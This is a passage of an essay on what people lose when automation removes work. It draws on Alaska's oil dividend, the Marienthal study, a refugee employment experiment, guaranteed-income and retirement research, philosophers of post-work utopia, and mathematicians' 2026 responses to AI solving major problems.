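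Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. The state constitution protects the money in the fund, but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the payment from about $2,050 per resident to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend has to go through the ordinary budget. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising bigger dividends, but the 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although consumer prices had more than tripled since then.

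Alaska's politicians had schools and roads to pay for, and the state has no income tax, so a full dividend would have meant cutting residents' services or raising their taxes. Alaskans who lost $1,000 could also still live on their wages. But the case shows how quickly a payment can shrink, even in a democracy where it is very popular. A state that halves a dividend keeps all its oil, so it lacks the restraint on an employer, who will soon lose workers after halving wages.

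### Shares, votes and timing

People would be safer if they owned the shares themselves. A government can cut a dividend like Alaska's by leaving it out of the budget, but it would have to pass a law or openly seize the shares to take them from millions of people, and the owners could go to court. However, people might sell their shares for too little. When Russia privatised its state companies in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares, and many sold the vouchers cheaply because they needed cash. A rule against selling would prevent that, but it would also stop people from using their shares to pay for an operation or start a business.

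Shares are also only as safe as the courts that enforce them. A ruler who controls the judges can confiscate a million small shareholdings as easily as he can cancel a dividend. This is a good reason to put voting rights and independent courts first, and the experience of Norway and the stronger Brazilian towns supports doing so. But votes need protection too. In every established democracy that has found oil, a government that cancelled an election would still have needed officials to carry out its orders, soldiers to enforce them and taxpayers to fund the rest of the budget. Nobody knows how well elections would survive if machines could fill all of these roles.

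A payment that depends on goodwill may last a long time, particularly where politicians compete for votes, but it can't replace the power to refuse. Votes and ownership come closer to replacing it, and each helps protect the other. Both are easier to win while people still have leverage. For example, a union that wants its members to own part of an automated port should demand the shares before the cranes can run without workers.

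## What people lose when they lose work

If every citizen owned shares that paid enough to live on and that no government could take away, nobody would need a job for the money. People might still miss other things their jobs had given them. Those things are hard to identify because people usually lose their work and their pay at the same time.

### An Austrian village without a factory

*The Marienthal investigation* (Oeser, 1939) describes Marienthal, a village near Vienna with 1,486 inhabitants. Nearly all of them depended on a textile factory that closed in 1929. When a team of psychologists arrived in late 1931, only about 80 people had jobs.

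In *Marienthal*, their 1933 book about the project, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel explain that everyone on the team was supposed to do more than observe. The researchers gave out second-hand clothes, taught dressmaking and arranged free visits from doctors, taking notes as they worked. They kept a file on each of the village's 478 families and studied the records of the library, the shops and the political clubs. Eighty people wrote down how they had spent a day. One unemployed man wrote, "In the meantime, midday comes around."

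*An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reported apathy in the village, although many political activists of the time expected mass unemployment to cause a revolt. Borrowing from the free library had fallen by half, even though people had far more time to read. They ignored free newspapers and left political organisations that no longer charged them a fee. Even the children expected less. The presents on their Christmas lists were worth 1.5 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for children from nearby villages with less unemployment.

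Marie Jahoda later tried to explain what the villagers had lost, arguing in the early 1980s that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, regular contact outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a recognised position in society and a reason to be active. Her interest in timetables and social position goes back to Marienthal, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Marie Jahoda*.

But the villagers were also desperately poor. They lived on an average of one schilling a day, and 70% of them ate meat at most once a week, usually horsemeat. When Lazarsfeld sorted them by attitude, the groups also differed in income:

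| Attitude | Share of villagers | Average monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: still hopeful and trying to improve their lives | 14% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned: expecting little, but coping | 47% | 30 schillings |
| Broken: no longer thinking about the future | 39% | 23 schillings |

Poverty could explain most of this pattern. Unemployment relief shrank the longer somebody was out of work, so the villagers who had been idle longest also tended to be the poorest. Hope may also have raised some villagers' incomes, since hopeful people were probably better at finding odd jobs.

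A comparison of men and women gives some evidence that idleness mattered too. The researchers secretly timed people crossing the main street and found that men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. Husbands and wives were equally poor, but the women still had households to run. But walking speed is a crude measure of wellbeing, and a mother with children to feed may hurry even if she is miserable.

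### Equal pay, with and without a job

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) used an experiment to separate the effects of work from those of income. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees who had not worked in the previous two weeks. The refugees had fled Myanmar for camps in Bangladesh, where the law forbids them to take ordinary jobs. The researchers randomly assigned 149 camp blocks to three groups for eight weeks.

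| Group | Blocks | Weekly pay | What people did for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka ($0.60) | Answered a five-minute survey |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka ($5.30) | Answered the same survey |
| Work | 83 | About 450 taka | Answered the survey and worked three days a week |

Four times each workday, the workers recorded what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, on sheets with pictures for people who could not read. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organisations needed the information to plan better services.

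The main measure of wellbeing combined depression, stress, life satisfaction and four similar scores. Compared with the control group, it rose by 0.21 in the work group and by only 0.06 in the cash group, which could have been chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed. The severity of their depression fell by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about a tenth of the others. A year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers had reduced it by 0.15. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

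The work and cash groups received the same amount of money, and jobs were assigned at random, so neither money nor differences in character can explain the difference between the groups. Marienthal had no group comparable to the refugees who were given cash but no work.

At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked how little pay they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. Most of these people then turned down 200 taka to answer a survey instead, so 55% of all the workers chose unpaid work over a sum roughly equal to the average refugee's savings when the study began.

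The study also allows a rough test of Jahoda's list.

| What Jahoda thought a job provides | What happened in the camps |
|---|---|
| A timetable | A printed calendar of workdays made no difference, though any regular job creates some routine |
| Contact outside the family | Workers had only about half a conversation more a day than the cash group |
| A common purpose | Workers' sense of their value to the community hardly rose, beyond what their standing in the family explained |
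| A recognised position | Workers felt more valuable to their families than the cash group did |
| A reason to be active | The idlest people did not benefit more than others, but workers felt worse with each day since they had last worked |

The clearest effect was on how people ranked themselves within their families, and it came almost entirely from men. Men with a job ranked themselves higher than before, while men who received only cash ranked themselves slightly lower. Women's rankings rose in both groups. Payment without work may therefore humiliate people who expect to be breadwinners. However, Hussam and colleagues did not experimentally vary family status, so they cannot be sure that the change in status caused the improvement in wellbeing.

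They also warn against applying the results to other kinds of work. This job was part-time, the employer was lenient, and people in the camps had little else to do. The cash group remained very poor, so the experiment can't show how people would feel if they had no work but plenty of money and interesting things to do.

### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger American experiment, which studied people who had more choice about how to spend their time. The research organisation OpenResearch followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose households had an average income of about $29,900 a year. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, whether or not they worked, and the rest received $50 a month.

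People who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week on average than the others. Most of the difference came from people who had no job, rather than from workers who shortened their week, and employment was about 4 percentage points lower. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* found no significant effect on people over 30, though the comparison by age was exploratory. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Households earned about 28 cents less for each extra dollar they received.

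Recipients spent more of the time they gained on leisure than on anything else, and did not spend significantly more on childcare or with friends. They were happier than the control group in the first year, but by the second year the difference was no longer statistically significant. By the end they were slightly less happy, though not significantly. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in the same people, whose stress fell sharply at first but whose mental health was no better after the first year.

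They may have got used to the money. But some studies of lottery winners have found lasting improvements, and winners keep their prize, whereas these payments were due to stop after three years. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a permanent income would make people happier.

The study also provides little evidence that people like their jobs too much to leave them. Few people can live on $12,000 a year, and somebody who quit a job in the first year would have needed another in the fourth. The study shows what people do with a supplement to their wages. Researchers would have to promise people a full income for life to learn whether they would work without needing to.

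### Retirement

Retired people come closer to that situation. Many have a pension for life, and nobody blames them for not having a job.

In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to compare people who retired from a job with people who retired after long-term unemployment. Retirement hardly changed the life satisfaction of those who had been working, but it made the unemployed considerably more satisfied, even though they had no job before or after. Hetschko and his colleagues' explanation is that people feel like failures when society expects them to work and they can't find a job, and that this feeling ends when the expectation does.

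If that is right, a good part of the harm of unemployment comes from other people's expectations and might fade in a society where hardly anyone worked. This explanation also fits the camps, where men without work seem to have felt that their families valued them less.

Other research on retirement is mixed. Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018) used the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions to separate the effects of retirement from those of the poor health that often leads to it, and found that retirement improved both health and life satisfaction. Rohwedder and Willis (2010), in *Mental Retirement*, compared the United States, England and other European countries and concluded that early retirement damaged people's memory. This evidence is weaker because the countries also differ in schooling and many other ways, but it is a reason for people without jobs to keep their minds busy.

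Retired people have advantages that a 20-year-old in an automated economy would lack. They can look back on a career, they usually feel they have earned their pension, and many look after grandchildren or a sick spouse. Their experience suggests that people can live well after they stop working, but it doesn't suggest that people could live well if they had never expected to be useful to anybody.

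### Can a life be good if nobody needs what you do?

The Irish philosopher John Danaher would welcome the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most paid work is bad for people and getting worse, because employers control too much of workers' lives and jobs are increasingly insecure. He worries more about automation outside work, because if machines also make discoveries and solve moral problems, people's efforts will have little effect on the world.

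Danaher's answer is a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and similar pursuits that matter little to anyone outside them. He thinks the skills, friendships and moral choices involved would still be real. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole by hand but chooses to hit it with a club.

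In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers machines that would make even most leisure unnecessary. If a pill kept people fit, they would have no practical reason to exercise, and if robots raised children better than parents could, parents might wonder whether they should step aside. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals or give one another goals. For example, if a woman wants her brother to write her wedding song himself, a machine can't do it for him, however good its songs are.

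In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)*, Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog (2016) argue that, besides earning money, people work to become excellent at something, contribute to society, belong to a community and win recognition. They think these goods are important enough that a just society should care who gets them. In a newspaper essay the same year, the Dalai Lama and Arthur Brooks claimed that everybody needs to be needed. They cited research in which older people who did not feel useful were nearly three times as likely to die early. This is weak evidence by itself, because illness makes people both less able to help others and more likely to die.

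The claim that being needed matters in itself is different from the claim that it makes people happy. Imagine two men who each cook dinner every evening for an elderly neighbour. The first man's neighbour would go hungry without him. If the second man stopped, a machine would immediately deliver an equally good meal, but he doesn't know this. Both men feel equally useful. If being needed matters in itself, the first man's life is still better in one respect, but surveying their moods couldn't establish whether that is true. Experiments can test only whether people feel worse when they believe that nobody needs them.

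The refugee camp experiment is evidence against the idea that money and free time are enough. Danaher could fairly reply that people in a crowded camp have few of the pursuits he has in mind. The job also gives him some support, because it did people good even though researchers had invented it for the experiment. But the workers believed that aid organisations would use their records, and they might have benefited much less if somebody had told them that the work was mainly meant to cheer them up.

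A government that created unnecessary jobs to keep people happy would face a serious problem. The people in those jobs could benefit from feeling needed only if they were needed or were deceived into believing it. They would be in the same position as an accountant who signs accounts that an agent has prepared without error.

Retirement is better evidence for Danaher and Bostrom, because it shows that many people are content without a job when others respect them. It also suggests that people may need to be needed mainly by those close to them, which would reconcile part of the dispute. Retired people may still matter a great deal to a grandchild when no employer needs them, and the refugees' gains were clearest in how they saw their place in the family. Automating factories and offices would leave that kind of need largely intact, and a father who no longer had to work would have more time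 for his children. Nobody has evidence about Bostrom's more extreme case, in which the children would be better off with the robot than with their father.

### What mathematicians want from mathematics

By 2026, AI could solve many of the problems that mathematicians had built their careers on. Most professional mathematicians still had their salaries, so their reactions suggest what skilled people fear losing besides income.

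On 11 September, Terence Tao published a declaration by himself and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the hardest in the subject (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he had urged his colleagues to ask what mathematics is for (Simons Foundation, 2026, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*).

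The declaration's answer is understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding, because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI company can now obtain and announce a solution without any of this happening. The medallists fear that solutions will pile up faster than people can absorb them. They also worry about students, who become mathematicians by struggling with problems that a machine could now solve for them.

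Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but refused to sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) argues, in objection, that some mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and value understanding largely as a means to that. For them, machines have taken over the goal itself. His own research group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models learned to prove them without the group's insights. He still finds the question interesting, but one of his main reasons for working on it has gone.

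Gowers also gives an example of valuable work that nobody needed. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes, which Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the new numbers rose by six each time. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he met them again at school.

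This supports Danaher and Bostrom, since the boy's efforts were worthwhile even though they were of no use to anyone else. But he did not know that Euler had already done the same work, and he hoped to prove the whole theorem, which nobody had yet done. A child today might not start if a machine could give the answer in minutes. Chess is an encouraging precedent, because millions of people still play it decades after a computer beat the world champion. But chess players mainly want to beat one another, while many mathematicians want to discover something new.

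Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he accepts that understanding is what matters but points out that the meaning of understanding has changed before. Some human proofs are already too long for any individual to fully absorb. He expects that mathematicians may have to work in groups to interpret what AI produces.

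If he is right, mathematicians will have plenty to do for some time. The medallists likewise say that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without people to develop them. But an AI system that can find a proof may soon be able to explain it better than a professor can. Mathematicians would then no longer be needed to explain proofs, though people could still want to understand them, which a machine can't do on their behalf.

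The medallists believe that other professions face the same problem, and this seems right wherever people learn by producing something. Catalini and colleagues, for example, worry about disappearing junior jobs. A law firm whose agent drafts the contracts may end up with nobody trained to check them. Schools have always set essays as practice, even though nobody needs the essays themselves. Firms could set practice work too, but they would have to pay trainees for work they did not need.

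The argument applies to fewer jobs than it may seem to. Patients want a correct diagnosis and care little whether the radiologist finds the scan illuminating. Once a machine reads scans more reliably than a radiologist and nobody needs to check it, a hospital has no reason to pay for a person's insight. Even in mathematics, governments pay for research partly because science and industry use the results. If machines supply those results, mathematicians who want to be paid to understand them will have to persuade taxpayers that human understanding is worth the money.
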